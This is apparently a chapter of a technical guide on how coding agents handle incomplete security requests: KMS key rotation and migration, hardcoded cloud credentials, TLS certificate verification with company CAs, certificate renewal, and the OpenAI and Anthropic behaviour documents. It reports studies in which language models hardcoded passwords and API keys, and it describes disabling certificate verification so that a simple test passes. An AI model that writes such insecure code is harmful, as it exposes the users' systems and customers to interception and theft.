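Rotating a KMS key is easier than changing the key in the environment variable, which means re-encrypting every row. After rotation, the service uses new key material for new requests and, according to AWS, keeps all the old material, so existing data stays readable without changes to the customer table. But rotation achieves less than many people assume. It does not replace existing data keys or re-encrypt any records, and AWS warns that it won't help if someone has stolen a data key.

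Every read now involves a network call. If a call takes 10 milliseconds, nobody will notice it on an account page, but the calls will add almost three hours to a nightly report that reads one million customers one at a time. AWS charges $1 a month per KMS key and $0.03 per 10,000 requests after the first 20,000, so running that report every night would cost about $90 a month. The price depends heavily on where the company keeps its keys. AWS's example with two dedicated HSMs comes to $2,388 a month, while Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service pricing* gives an example of a single-tenant HSM at $3,500 a month with no charge per operation.

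The key service also limits requests. AWS's *Request quotas* gives a default of 10,000 symmetric operations per second in most regions, 20,000 in some and 100,000 in three. All the applications in an account and region share this quota, so a carelessly written report could slow down the company's other systems. AWS suggests caching data keys, which reduces calls by reusing one key for several records. But a stolen data key then exposes more customers' records, and the log no longer includes every read.

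If the service is unreachable, the application can't read tax numbers or save new ones unless it has a cached data key. Some errors, such as a timeout, are worth retrying, but others, such as a disabled key, will persist until an administrator acts. The agent has to decide what the sign-up page does until encryption works again, and it should not save the number unencrypted, even temporarily.

A company can also erase data by destroying the key that encrypts it. This works on backups too, but it is easy to do by accident. AWS waits 7 to 30 days before deleting a KMS key, and an administrator can cancel the deletion during that time. After that, nobody can recover the data. AWS cannot tell the company how many records depend on a key, so it recommends disabling the key rather than deleting it when in doubt. An agent cleaning up Terraform files (text files that describe a company's cloud resources)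 should be especially careful, because removing a KMS key from them and applying the change schedules the key for deletion.

Destroying a key is much less useful for erasing a single customer's data. The application can delete that customer's wrapped data key, but older database backups still contain it. Destroying the KMS key would make every other customer's tax number unreadable too. Giving each customer a separate KMS key would solve this but cost $1 million a month for a million customers.

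### Migrating one million records

Suppose the shop launches with the environment variable, and a security review a year later requires the KMS. By then it has one million encrypted tax numbers. The hours below are illustrative:

| Step | Staff hours |
|---|---|
| Create the KMS key and give the application access | 6 |
| Add columns for the new ciphertext and the wrapped key | 4 |
| Release code that reads both formats, then code that writes the new one | 12 |
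| Write and test a job that converts old rows and can resume after a failure | 8 |
| Run the job, then decrypt each new value and compare it with the old one | 4 |
| Remove the old column, the old code and the old key | 6 |
| Total | 40 |

The third step needs two releases because servers don't all update at once. If one server starts writing the new format while another can read only the old one, some customers' pages will fail. The conversion job must also check that a row hasn't changed since the job read it, or it could overwrite a customer's correction with the previous number.

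The automated part of the work is quick. If each row takes 20 milliseconds, half for the key service and half for the database, one worker takes 5.6 hours to convert the table and about as long to check it. Twenty workers take about 33 minutes for both. Together they send the key service 1,000 requests per second, a tenth of AWS's lowest default limit, and the two million requests cost about $6.

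Old backups contain tax numbers encrypted under the old key, so the company needs that key to restore them. It should move the key to restricted storage and destroy it once the last of those backups expires, which may take weeks. If someone has already copied both the key and the database, the migration doesn't protect the stolen tax numbers, and customers usually can't change them.

If a wrong default would take 40 hours to fix and the other figures are the same as in the signing example, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of a wrong default is above about 0.3%. Asking saves far less time if a colleague will review the code before it stores any real data, because changing the design then might take only an hour or two.

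### Clues in the repository

The agent should still look before it asks. A search for the names that AWS, Google and Microsoft keys have in Terraform, together with AWS permissions and client calls, takes seconds:

```
grep -rnE "aws_kms_key|google_kms_crypto_key|azurerm_key_vault_key|kms:|client\(.kms" .
```

| Clue | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `aws_kms_key` in a Terraform file | Someone has defined a KMS key | Whether the key exists yet, and whether it is for customer records |
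| An import of `boto3`, AWS's Python library | The code probably uses some AWS service | Whether that service is KMS |
| `kms:GenerateDataKey` in the application's role | The application may request data keys | Whether its own code ever does so |
| An `encrypt_field` helper with recent callers | The team already has a way to encrypt fields | Whether company policy allows it for tax numbers |

Permissions are the easiest clue to misread. An application that uploads files to an encrypted storage bucket may need `kms:GenerateDataKey` even if it encrypts nothing itself, because Amazon's storage service requests a data key for each upload. A sample AWS policy gives the same permission to AWS's logging service just to encrypt logs.

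An existing encryption helper is usually the best evidence of which key and storage format the team has chosen. If the application already uses the helper to encrypt bank account numbers, the agent can use it for tax numbers and say so in its reply. The agent should read the helper first, because a function called `encrypt_field` may get its key from an environment variable rather than the key service.

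If the agent finds no sign of a key service in the repository, that is weak evidence that the company doesn't run one. Larger companies often keep Terraform files in a separate repository that belongs to a platform team, and the agent may not have access to it. With AWS's `DryRun` option, the agent can check whether a request for a key would succeed without generating one. But the agent often runs under the developer's account, so a refusal doesn't show that the production application lacks access.

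The agent's question is more useful if it includes what the search found, for example, "Terraform defines a key called `customer-data`. Should I use it to encrypt tax numbers, or does the company have a shared encryption library?" If the search found nothing, the agent can ask whether another team manages encryption keys for customer data.

### Working before the answer arrives

The agent can start before it gets an answer if it limits the key service to two functions. One wraps a data key and the other unwraps it:

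```python
class KmsWrapper:
    def __init__(self, client, key_id):
        self.client, self.key_id = client, key_id

    def wrap(self, data_key, context):
        return self.client.encrypt(
            KeyId=self.key_id, Plaintext=data_key,
            EncryptionContext=context)["CiphertextBlob"]

    def unwrap(self, wrapped_key, context):
        return self.client.decrypt(
            KeyId=self.key_id, CiphertextBlob=wrapped_key,
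            EncryptionContext=context)["Plaintext"]
```

The rest of the application generates a 32-byte data key, encrypts the record and calls `wrap`. For tests, the agent can write a second class with the same two functions and a temporary AES key in memory. That class must never run in production, because every tax number saved with it would become unreadable when the program restarts. Until someone configures a real key, the production application should exit at startup and display "key service not configured".

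This design also makes a wrong guess easier to correct. If the shop had begun with data keys wrapped under a local AES key, moving to the KMS would mean unwrapping one million small keys and wrapping them again. The encrypted tax numbers and the database columns would stay the same. As with a signing key, the move doesn't help if someone has already copied the local key.

One limit of the interface is that it needs a permission the code may not have in production. AWS requires `kms:Encrypt` for the call inside `wrap`, but a security team that expects ordinary envelope encryption may have granted only `kms:GenerateDataKey` and `kms:Decrypt`. In that case, the code would pass every local test but fail in production. Replacing `wrap` with a function that returns a new data key in both plaintext and wrapped form would fix this. The agent would still have to find out which programs should be allowed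 to unwrap keys.

Moving to another cloud can cause a similar problem. AWS accepts an encryption context only with symmetric keys, and Azure has no equivalent for wrapping with an RSA key. The application would then have to tie each record to its customer during local encryption by passing the customer ID in place of `None` in the calls to AES.

The two functions also don't determine the data format. The company's shared library may store the wrapped key and the ciphertext together in one column, and a billing program may rely on that layout. Support staff may need to look up customers by tax number, which is impossible when the numbers are encrypted with random nonces. Those lookups require another column with a keyed hash of the tax number, a fingerprint that only someone with a separate secret key can compute.

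Legal and contractual duties are also unspecified. A contract may require that keys stay in a particular country, that the customer controls them, or that the company logs every read. A requirement to log every read could rule out caching. The agent should ask whether any such duties apply before it saves real customer data.

### Credentials in infrastructure code

Connecting the application to a real KMS key usually means writing Terraform for the key and its permissions. An agent could undo the benefit of the KMS by putting an AWS access key in the same files. The access key is unnecessary because an application running on AWS can get temporary credentials through its role, so the Python code above passes no credentials to `boto3`.

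In August 2024, *Provisioning cloud infrastructure the wrong way, but faster*, by the security company Trail of Bits, described asking ChatGPT 4o and Claude Sonnet for Terraform code to create a Windows machine on Azure. Both models put an administrator password in the code, though Claude added a reminder to change it. When asked for code to generate passwords, both used Python's `random` module, which isn't suitable for secrets.

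Application code had the same problem. Leon (2024), in *LLMs are Teaching Developers to Hardcode API Keys*, asked several models for code to send a message through Slack and charge a card through Stripe, and most of them wrote the access key into the code. Stripe's documentation also hard-coded the key at the time, but Slack's recommended environment variables. GPT-4o used environment variables in one view of the VS Code editor and hard-coded the secret in another.

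Later work suggests the problem continued, although none of it isolates what a current model does when a request omits the credentials. Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026), in *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 89 scenarios based on insecure infrastructure scripts from GitHub. Hard-coded secrets accounted for 154 of the 341 insecure scripts behind those scenarios. Only 7% of the models' outputs were fully secure, and 75% of GPT-4o's were insecure and came without a warning. Adding the word "secure" to the request raised GPT-4o's secure share to 17% but barely changed Gemini's. The scenarios invited insecure answers, for example by requesting a weak algorithm, so these figures reflect whether the models object to a bad instruction more than what they do by default.

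Data from real projects has a different weakness, because it mixes the effect of the coding agent with the effects of the developer and the project. GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, examined public GitHub commits (saved sets of code changes) from 2025. Secrets leaked in 3.2% of commits made with the coding agent Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool alone, because developers still decide what to publish. Developers who use coding agents may also work on different kinds of projects.

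Listing the required security settings in the request can greatly increase how often the generated code passes security checks. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) tested seven models on writing Terraform for AWS storage, networks and KMS keys, and checked the results with two security scanners. With no security instructions, Claude Opus 4 produced 4 configurations that passed the more lenient scanner, Trivy. When the prompt listed the required settings, 124 of 134 passed. On the stricter scanner, Checkov, the number that passed rose from 0 to 31. The most common Checkov failures concerned event notifications and copies of data in a second region, which many companies don't need, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean the code is unsafe.

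GPT-5.4 benefited less from detailed instructions. It often tried to encrypt logs with a KMS key but made the key and the log depend on each other, which Terraform can't resolve. Showing it the scanners' findings helped more. In a second round, 61% of its valid configurations passed Trivy, up from 18% in the first. An agent can run a scanner itself before handing over the code. The scanner may catch a password in a Terraform file, but the agent can't learn from it which KMS key the company wants for tax numbers.

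## An internal service that uses the company's own certificate authority

When a certificate check fails, an agent can usually find the information it needs on the machine where it is working or in the server's reply, whereas the information about where a signing key has to live or which KMS key to use is often in a contract or another team's repository.

Suppose a developer has a Python script that downloads the day's orders from an internal service, using the Requests library:

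```python
import requests

url = "https://orders.corp.example.com/today"
orders = requests.get(url, timeout=10).json()
```

The script fails, and the developer pastes the error into the chat and asks for a fix:

```
SSLError: [SSL: CERTIFICATE_VERIFY_FAILED] certificate verify failed:
unable to get local issuer certificate
```

The developer hasn't mentioned who issued the service's certificate, and the right fix depends on that.

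### How a program checks a certificate

HTTPS relies on TLS, a protocol that encrypts a connection and lets the client check which server it has reached. The manual page for Python's TLS module, Python's *ssl*, describes certificates as a chain that runs from the server's own certificate up to a root, which is a CA certificate that signs itself. The check works roughly like this:

1. The server sends its certificate, together with the certificates of any intermediate CAs between it and the root.
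2. The client checks the signature on the server's certificate with the issuer's public key, then checks the issuer's certificate in the same way, and continues up the chain.
3. The client looks for a CA in its trust store at which the chain can end.
4. The client checks that the certificates are within their dates and that the server's certificate contains the host name it asked for.
5. The server proves that it holds the matching private key, so an attacker can't simply copy the certificate and present it.

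In the example, the chain never reached a CA that Requests trusts. This usually happens because the company runs its own CA. According to Chainguard's *How to use incert to create container images with built-in custom certificates*, companies often do this for internal services for security or control, and sometimes because of regulation.

The other common reason is a proxy that inspects employees' traffic. It decrypts each connection and encrypts it again using a new certificate signed by its own CA. The cause is probably a private CA if only internal services fail, or a proxy if a public site such as pypi.org fails too and its certificate comes from an issuer with the company's name.

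The end of the error message can rule out both. "Certificate has expired" and "hostname mismatch" point to a problem with the server or the address, which a change to the trust store won't fix. A server that doesn't send its intermediate certificate can also cause the error in the example, even if the client trusts the root. In that case, the server's owner should fix it.

### Three repairs

The quickest fix is to add `verify=False` to the call, which turns off certificate verification. The agent can instead add the company's CA to the trust store the script uses, or pin the server's certificate so that the script accepts only that certificate, usually recognised by its fingerprint.

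To see how these differ, consider an attacker who can redirect the script's traffic, for example by taking over a router or forging the replies that translate host names into addresses. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Okara*, tested Android apps with three attacks of this kind, and the same attacks separate the three repairs:

| The attacker presents | Verification off | Company CA trusted | Certificate pinned |
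|---|---|---|---|
| A certificate from a CA the attacker has just created | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| A genuine certificate for a different host name | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| A certificate for the right name from a CA the client trusts | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |

With verification off, the attacker needs no special access to any CA. They can create a certificate in seconds, and the script will accept it and open an encrypted connection to them. They can then read the password or token that the script sends, forward the request to the real service, and change the orders on the way back.

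Once the script trusts the company's CA and checks names, the attacker needs either the server's private key or a fraudulent certificate from a trusted CA. Trusting the company's CA carries some risk, because anyone who controls its signing key can also impersonate other sites to the script, such as a bank or a payment service. If the script connects only to internal services, the agent can reduce this risk by giving it a trust store that contains only the company's CA, which also protects the script from mistakes by public CAs.

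Pinning is the strictest fix, but it fails whenever the service gets a new certificate. The developer then gets another certificate error and may well turn verification off to make the script work. Pinning suits a company that controls both the client and the service and can update the pin before each renewal. For an ordinary internal script, trusting the company's CA is usually better.

Apps can stay vulnerable for years after someone weakens these checks. Yang and colleagues found that 8,374 of 37,349 apps (22%) were vulnerable, with a median vulnerable lifespan of more than 1,300 days. They traced 41% of the vulnerabilities to third-party libraries, so many app developers had probably never seen the faulty code. These figures cover only phone apps, and fewer outsiders examine internal scripts.

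### Why switching verification off passes a simple test

A developer who asks for a fix will probably rerun the script to see whether the orders arrive, and all three repairs pass that test. HTTPX's *SSL*, a manual page for a similar Python library, gives a similar example with a site whose certificate has expired. The normal call fails, but the call with `verify=False` returns "200 OK", the standard code for success.

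A useful test checks that the client refuses a bad server. In this one, `untrusted_server` is a local server whose certificate comes from a CA that the test has just created:

```python
import pytest
import requests
from orders import fetch_orders

def test_rejects_unknown_ca(untrusted_server):
    with pytest.raises(requests.exceptions.SSLError):
        fetch_orders(untrusted_server.url)
```

If the code sets `verify=False`, no error occurs and the test fails. Another test should use a certificate that a trusted CA issued for a different host name, because some code checks the certificate chain but not the name.

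*Advanced Usage*, part of the manual for the Requests library, says that `verify=False` may be useful in local development or testing but makes an application vulnerable to interception. An agent that uses it for a quick diagnosis should remove it before handing over the code, and shouldn't send real credentials while verification is off.

Code can also skip certificate verification without containing `verify=False`. In *CURL_CA_BUNDLE= disables certificate verification*, owtaylor reported that setting the `CURL_CA_BUNDLE` environment variable to an empty value turned off verification in Requests. The maintainers agreed that this was a bug and prepared a fix, but people had been recommending the empty value as a workaround. An agent that finds an empty `CURL_CA_BUNDLE` in an old build script should treat it as a possible security problem.

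### Why a fix in one program doesn't reach another

Suppose the agent installs the company's CA in the operating system's trust store. The command-line tool curl now connects, but the Python script may still fail, because Requests normally uses a list of CAs from a separate Python package, certifi. Other languages have their own arrangements:

| Program | CAs it trusts by default | Setting | What the setting does |
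|---|---|---|---|
| Python with Requests | The certifi list | `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` | Replaces the list |
| Python's standard library | OpenSSL's default file and directory | `SSL_CERT_FILE` | Replaces the file |
| Node.js | Mozilla's list, included with Node.js | `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` | Adds the CAs in a file |
| Node.js | Mozilla's list, included with Node.js | `NODE_USE_SYSTEM_CA=1` | Adds the operating system's CAs |
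| Java | Usually `cacerts` in the Java installation | `javax.net.ssl.trustStore` | Replaces the store |
| Go on Linux | The system's files and directories | `SSL_CERT_FILE` | Replaces the default file |

The difference between adding and replacing matters. If the agent points `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` at a file that contains only the company's CA, the orders arrive, but a later call to a public payment service fails. A script that needs both should use a file with both sets of CAs. On Debian and Ubuntu, an administrator can copy the company's certificate into `/usr/local/share/ca-certificates` and run `update-ca-certificates`, which adds it to the combined file:

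```
export REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE=/etc/ssl/certs/ca-certificates.crt
```

If `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` is missing, Requests tries `CURL_CA_BUNDLE`. It doesn't use `SSL_CERT_FILE`. In *Support SSL_CERT_FILE and SSL_CERT_DIR env vars*, Hoger proposed adding it, but the current manual still lists only the other two variables. Requests also ignores `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` when a program sends a "prepared request" without merging the environment settings, so a correct variable can appear to have no effect.

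Node.js doesn't use the operating system's certificate store by default, according to its guide to company networks. The `NODE_USE_SYSTEM_CA` setting changes this in versions 22.19.0 and 24.6.0 onwards, so the agent should check the installed version first. `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` has to be in the environment that launches the program. Sitecore's *Walkthrough*, written for a web publishing product, warns that loading it from a `.env` file with the dotenv library has no effect, because Node.js has already started by then.

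In Java, the same failure appears as "PKIX path building failed". GoLinuxCloud's *How to Find the Correct Java cacerts File Used by an Application* attributes most failed repairs to people editing the wrong file. A server may have several Java installations, and products such as Tomcat and Elasticsearch may include their own. If someone has set `javax.net.ssl.trustStore`, Java doesn't read `cacerts`, so importing the company's CA into it has no effect.

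The same variable can also behave differently across operating systems. `SSL_CERT_FILE` had no effect on Go programs on Windows and macOS until version 1.27, released in August (Go, 2026). A developer using an older version of Go on a Mac could therefore set the variable correctly and still get the error, while the same program worked on a Linux server.

Containers, which package a program with its own file system, need the CA separately. Docker advises users to make sure that the containers themselves trust any internal or proxy certificates. If a build has several stages, the agent should install the CA in the last one, because files from earlier stages don't reach the finished image unless the build copies them. For a Debian image with the certificate saved beside the Dockerfile, these lines are enough:

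```
COPY company-root.crt /usr/local/share/ca-certificates/
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y ca-certificates \
    && update-ca-certificates
ENV REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE=/etc/ssl/certs/ca-certificates.crt
```

The `ENV` line is for Requests. A Node.js program in the same image would need its own setting.

Pointing Requests to the right file doesn't always work. In *Can connect to URL with curl but not with requests*, a thread on Python's forum, a Linux user had installed a certificate system-wide and confirmed that it was in the combined file. The user could connect with curl but not with Requests, even after naming the file in the code. A possible explanation is Python 3.13's stricter default checks, which may reject older or malformed certificates that other programs accept. An internal CA can therefore work for years and then fail after a Python upgrade. If the error is about a missing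 field in the certificate, the company should reissue it.

### Finding the right CA

An agent can inspect all of this before it asks the developer anything. The following commands display the certificates that the server sends, any trust settings in the environment, the CAs that an administrator has added on Debian or Red Hat systems, and the default files for Python and Requests:

```
openssl s_client -connect orders.corp.example.com:443 \
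    -servername orders.corp.example.com -showcerts </dev/null
env | grep -E "CA_BUNDLE|SSL_CERT|NODE_EXTRA_CA|NODE_USE_SYSTEM"
ls /usr/local/share/ca-certificates /etc/pki/ca-trust/source/anchors
python -c "import ssl; print(ssl.get_default_verify_paths())"
python -c "from requests.utils import DEFAULT_CA_BUNDLE_PATH as p; print(p)"
```

Suppose the server's certificate comes from "Example Corp Issuing CA 2", and the administrator's directory contains a root certificate for Example Corp. The agent can test the match by passing that file to Requests:

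```python
requests.get(url, timeout=10,
             verify="/usr/local/share/ca-certificates/example-corp-root.crt")
```

If the call succeeds, the chain leads to that root and the host name is correct. The test takes a second and changes nothing on the server.

At that point, asking the developer is rarely worthwhile. Suppose that the chance of having the wrong CA is now one in 1,000, that a mistake would take eight hours to fix, and that the developer could answer nine times in ten. By the earlier rule, asking would save 0.001 × 0.9 × 8 hours on average, or about 26 seconds, while answering takes six minutes. The agent can make the change and report which file it used. Looking is still better than guessing, even if the guess would usually be right, because looking takes so little time.

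The agent also has to find out where the script will run. A variable set in the developer's terminal won't exist on the production server, so the setting belongs in the deployment configuration. If the agent is working in a cloud sandbox with its own proxy, the error may come from the sandbox alone. In that case, adding the proxy's CA to the company's production image would make that image trust a CA it doesn't need.

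A model can't always tell by inspection whether a CA is legitimate. The server may send its root certificate with the rest of the chain, but an attacker who has redirected the connection can also send a root and name it "Example Corp Root CA". If the model saved that certificate and trusted it, the script would accept the attacker's server even though verification appeared to be on.

The agent therefore needs a copy of the CA certificate from a source that the attacker couldn't have changed by redirecting this connection. A certificate that the company's IT department installed on the laptop is good evidence. So is one that other teams' production images already use, especially if the build compares it with a known checksum. A file that someone added to the repository last week with the message "fix SSL" is much weaker evidence, because that person may have saved it from the same connection.

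If the agent finds no reliable copy of the company's root certificate, it should ask, "The orders service uses a certificate from Example Corp Issuing CA 2, which isn't installed on this machine. Where does your company publish its root certificate?" A developer who doesn't know can forward the question to IT. The agent should also ask when it finds two company CAs and can't tell whether one is retired or only for testing. If a public site suddenly presents a certificate from an unknown issuer on a machine with no known proxy, somebody may be intercepting the connection, and the agent should report it without changing any trust settings.

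### Choosing a certificate for a new service

In a second request, this time on the server side, the developer has written a new stock service and asks the agent to "add HTTPS". The service needs a private key and a certificate, and the agent has to decide where the certificate will come from.

The fastest option is a self-signed certificate, which a single OpenSSL command can create. As the Python manual explains, such a certificate is its own root, and nobody else has that root in their trust store, so every client needs a copy. If a company has 20 services with self-signed certificates and 30 machines that use all of them, administrators have to install 600 certificates, and install a new copy on every machine whenever one is replaced. With a company CA, they install one root on each of the 30 machines. Developers who find a self-signed certificate on a service they need are also likely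 to use `verify=False`, which brings back the first problem. A self-signed certificate is fine for a test on one laptop.

If the company has a CA that its machines already trust, a certificate from that CA is usually the best choice for an internal service. The agent needs to find out how to request one. Some companies use a web form or a ticket queue, and others issue certificates automatically through a tool such as cert-manager. The agent shouldn't create another CA just because it can't find the existing one. Every client would have to trust the new CA, and its signing key would need at least as much protection as the release key discussed earlier.

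A public CA can also issue certificates for internal services, usually through ACME (Automated Certificate Management Environment), a protocol for obtaining and renewing certificates automatically. An ACME client requests a certificate, then proves that it controls the host name by completing a challenge from the CA. The client may have to place a token on the web server, answer a special TLS connection, or add a record to the domain's DNS, the public directory that translates names into addresses. The CA checks the result and then issues the certificate.

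The web and TLS challenges don't work if a public CA can't reach the service from the internet. The DNS challenge can still work for `stock.corp.example.com`, because the company can publish a record for a domain it owns. It can't work for a name such as `stock.local`, because nobody can prove control of that name on the public internet. Public CAs also record the certificates they issue in public logs, so outsiders could learn the service's name.

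For the DNS challenge, the ACME client normally needs permission to change DNS records each time it requests a certificate. Anyone who steals the client's DNS credentials may be able to redirect the company's websites. *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*, by the free public CA Let's Encrypt, described plans for a new challenge in 2026 that uses a permanent DNS record. An administrator would add the record once, and the client would need no further access to DNS.

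Some internal services also require each client to present its own certificate, which is called mutual TLS. Let's Encrypt set 8 July 2026 as the last day it would issue client certificates, and by then only to existing users of them. A company that wants mutual TLS between its services will therefore probably need its own CA for the client certificates, even if the servers use public ones.

### Shorter lifetimes and renewal

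All certificates expire, whoever issues them. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) reduces the maximum lifetime of public certificates in stages from 398 days to 47. Of the 30 certificate issuers that voted, 25 supported the change and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla voted in favour.

The Forum argued that the facts in a certificate become less reliable with age, for example because a domain may get a new owner. A CA can revoke a certificate early, but clients often don't learn of it in time. Clients reliably enforce expiry dates, so a short lifetime limits how long an attacker can use a stolen key.

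*SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the date of each stage. The last two columns below assume that a service renews its certificate two thirds of the way through its life, as Let's Encrypt suggests:

| Issued from | Maximum lifetime | Renewed after | Renewals per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 133 days | 2.7 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 67 days | 5.5 |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 31 days | 11.6 |

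According to the CA/Browser Forum (2026), the 200-day limit was in force in July 2026 and the later reductions were still scheduled. If each manual renewal takes 20 minutes, a company with 20 services spends about 18 hours a year on renewals now and would spend 78 hours a year from 2029. A missed renewal is a bigger danger, because every client that checks certificates will then refuse to connect.

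The period for which a CA can reuse an earlier domain check is also shrinking, to 10 days by March 2029. By then, almost every renewal will need a fresh check, so an administrator who completes the DNS challenge by hand today would have to do so about once a month.

CAs can set shorter limits than the Forum requires. DigiCert, a large commercial CA, has limited its public certificates to 199 days since 24 February 2026, to stay safely below the maximum. Let's Encrypt still issues most of its certificates for 90 days and also offers six-day ones. It plans to cut its default lifetime to 64 days on 10 February 2027 and to 45 days on 16 February 2028.

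An agent that relies on the current lifetime can therefore write code that works now and fails later. For example, renewing every 60 days leaves 30 days to deal with a failure if the certificate lasts 90 days, but only four if it lasts 64. A 45-day certificate would expire 15 days before each renewal, leaving the service unusable until then. The renewal job should calculate the date from the certificate itself or use ACME Renewal Information, which lets the CA tell the client when to renew.

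Saving the new certificate to disk isn't enough, because many servers read the file only when they start. The agent has to add a step that reloads or restarts the service, and then check the certificate that clients actually receive:

```
openssl s_client -connect stock.corp.example.com:443 \
    -servername stock.corp.example.com </dev/null 2>/dev/null \
    | openssl x509 -noout -enddate
```

A daily job can run this command and alert someone if the certificate expires in fewer than, say, ten days. A six-day certificate needs a much shorter threshold.

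The Forum's limits don't apply to a company's private CA, which can issue certificates for five years or for one day. A five-year certificate needs replacing less often, but a stolen key stays useful for longer, and the person who knew how to replace the certificate may have left by the time it expires. The agent should check how long a recent certificate from the company's CA lasts instead of assuming 47 days or a year. The company's root certificate expires too, so images that contain it need the new root before then.

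The agent can usually tell which kind of certificate the company prefers by looking at neighbouring services. If the orders and billing services both present certificates from Example Corp Issuing CA 2, requested through cert-manager in their deployment files, the agent can copy that arrangement for the stock service, which will probably include the renewal and reload steps.

The neighbouring services don't show who will connect to the new one. A supplier's computer or an employee's own phone won't normally trust the company's CA, so a service that they connect to needs a public certificate. If the repository doesn't show whether such devices will connect, the agent can ask, "Will anyone connect to the stock service from a device that the company doesn't manage?" While it waits, it can test with a temporary certificate and, as in the tax-number example, prevent the production service from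 starting without a real one.

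## What OpenAI and Anthropic tell models to do when a request is incomplete

OpenAI and Anthropic each explain when their models should search for missing information, ask the user or make an assumption. Each does so in a general document on model behaviour, which it uses in training, and in separate advice for people who build or use coding agents. In the general documents, both companies favour asking when a mistake would have serious consequences, but some of the practical advice is for agents to keep working no matter what information is missing.

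### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now take more consequential actions and so need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. A signing request that doesn't mention the key is one of those situations.

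In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new spec with the previous one. By his account, a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction and, if it can, cover several readings of an ambiguous request. Otherwise it should ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with users who might regret a request on reflection, but it must not treat its prediction of their decision as their actual decision. A model that suspects the release key belongs in hardware can therefore say so, but it shouldn't impose a hardware design on a developer who has considered one and chosen to keep the key in a file.

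A new subsection of OpenAI's Model Spec, "Consider context carefully", covers what a model learns from files, tools and earlier conversations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action is expensive. OpenAI's example is an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if a supplier's bank details have changed. The model should also consider whether what it remembers is out of date, and it shouldn't treat a single request as a standing preference. If a developer used a key file for a hobby project last month, the model can infer very little from that about their employer's release key.

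Earlier versions of the Model Spec were simpler. The first, from May 2024, told models to ask clarifying questions in a live conversation if a request was very unclear, and not to ask when a program was calling them. The February 2025 version included the rule "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Mowshowitz lists this rule as a guideline in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Guidelines are the weakest kind of rule, and context alone can override them.

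OpenAI (2025) told models to give a robust answer or a safe guess when intent was unclear, stating assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. By October 2025, stronger rules also covered agents. An agent unsure of the user's goals had to minimise irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. It also had to work within an agreed "scope of autonomy", which sets out what it may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. But in the same document, OpenAI told models to assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want, and to avoid trivial questions.

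The October 2026 revision weakened one of these protections, at least formally. It moved the rule on controlling side effects from root level, where neither users nor developers could override it, to user level. Either can now override it with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but he reports an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference because of what users could already authorise. Overall, he considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

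His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle hard cases. This arguably applies to the bill-paying example, since changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud and most people would stop and check. A request to "write a script that signs our releases" doesn't look suspicious, and a model needs some knowledge of code signing to see any reason to ask. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so the text shows what the company wants more reliably than what a given model will do.

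### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on explanation than on rules. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles of action, and thinks the difference has grown.

Anthropic asks Claude to interpret what a person wants right now "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several options, and someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new arguments. Claude should also consider the person's deeper goal. A developer who asks it to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them.

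Anthropic uses the term "background desiderata" for the unstated standards a reply should meet. People may not mention these even when asked to describe their goals. For example, a developer probably doesn't want Claude to switch to another programming language. Keeping private keys out of the repository is a similar standard that few developers would think to include in a request.

Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what people "really" want, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so Anthropic advises Claude to look for a way to ask someone while it continues with other work, or to make its choices clear and reversible. Claude should be especially careful before a potentially destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

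### Applying both texts to the signing request

Under both texts, the agent can choose the name of the signature file without asking, but it should report any important assumption about the key and shouldn't publish a signed release based on a guess.

Both texts are less clear about creating the key. Writing `release-key.pem` to a disk deletes nothing, and the developer can remove the file afterward, so it doesn't look like a destructive or irreversible action. But it becomes very hard to reverse once customers install software that trusts the matching public key. An agent could follow either text and still leave the company with the wrong kind of key unless it thinks ahead to the first release.

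OpenAI's assumption about average users can also lead a model to the wrong default. Most people who ask for a signing script may well have no hardware device, which would make a key file the natural choice. But a company with a publicly trusted code-signing certificate is not a typical user, and using a key file would break the rules for its certificate. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that "care", one of the five values, includes following professional norms and doing work people can rely on. That supports checking for a certificate before writing the script, but a model still has to know the norm.

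Anthropic's test of genuine ambiguity has a similar limit, because the request seems clear if the model has never considered that the key might be in a device. Neither company says how likely or how serious a mistake must be before the model should ask. The earlier rule gave a threshold of 0.7% for the production tool, but a model given only the general wording could reasonably set it much higher.

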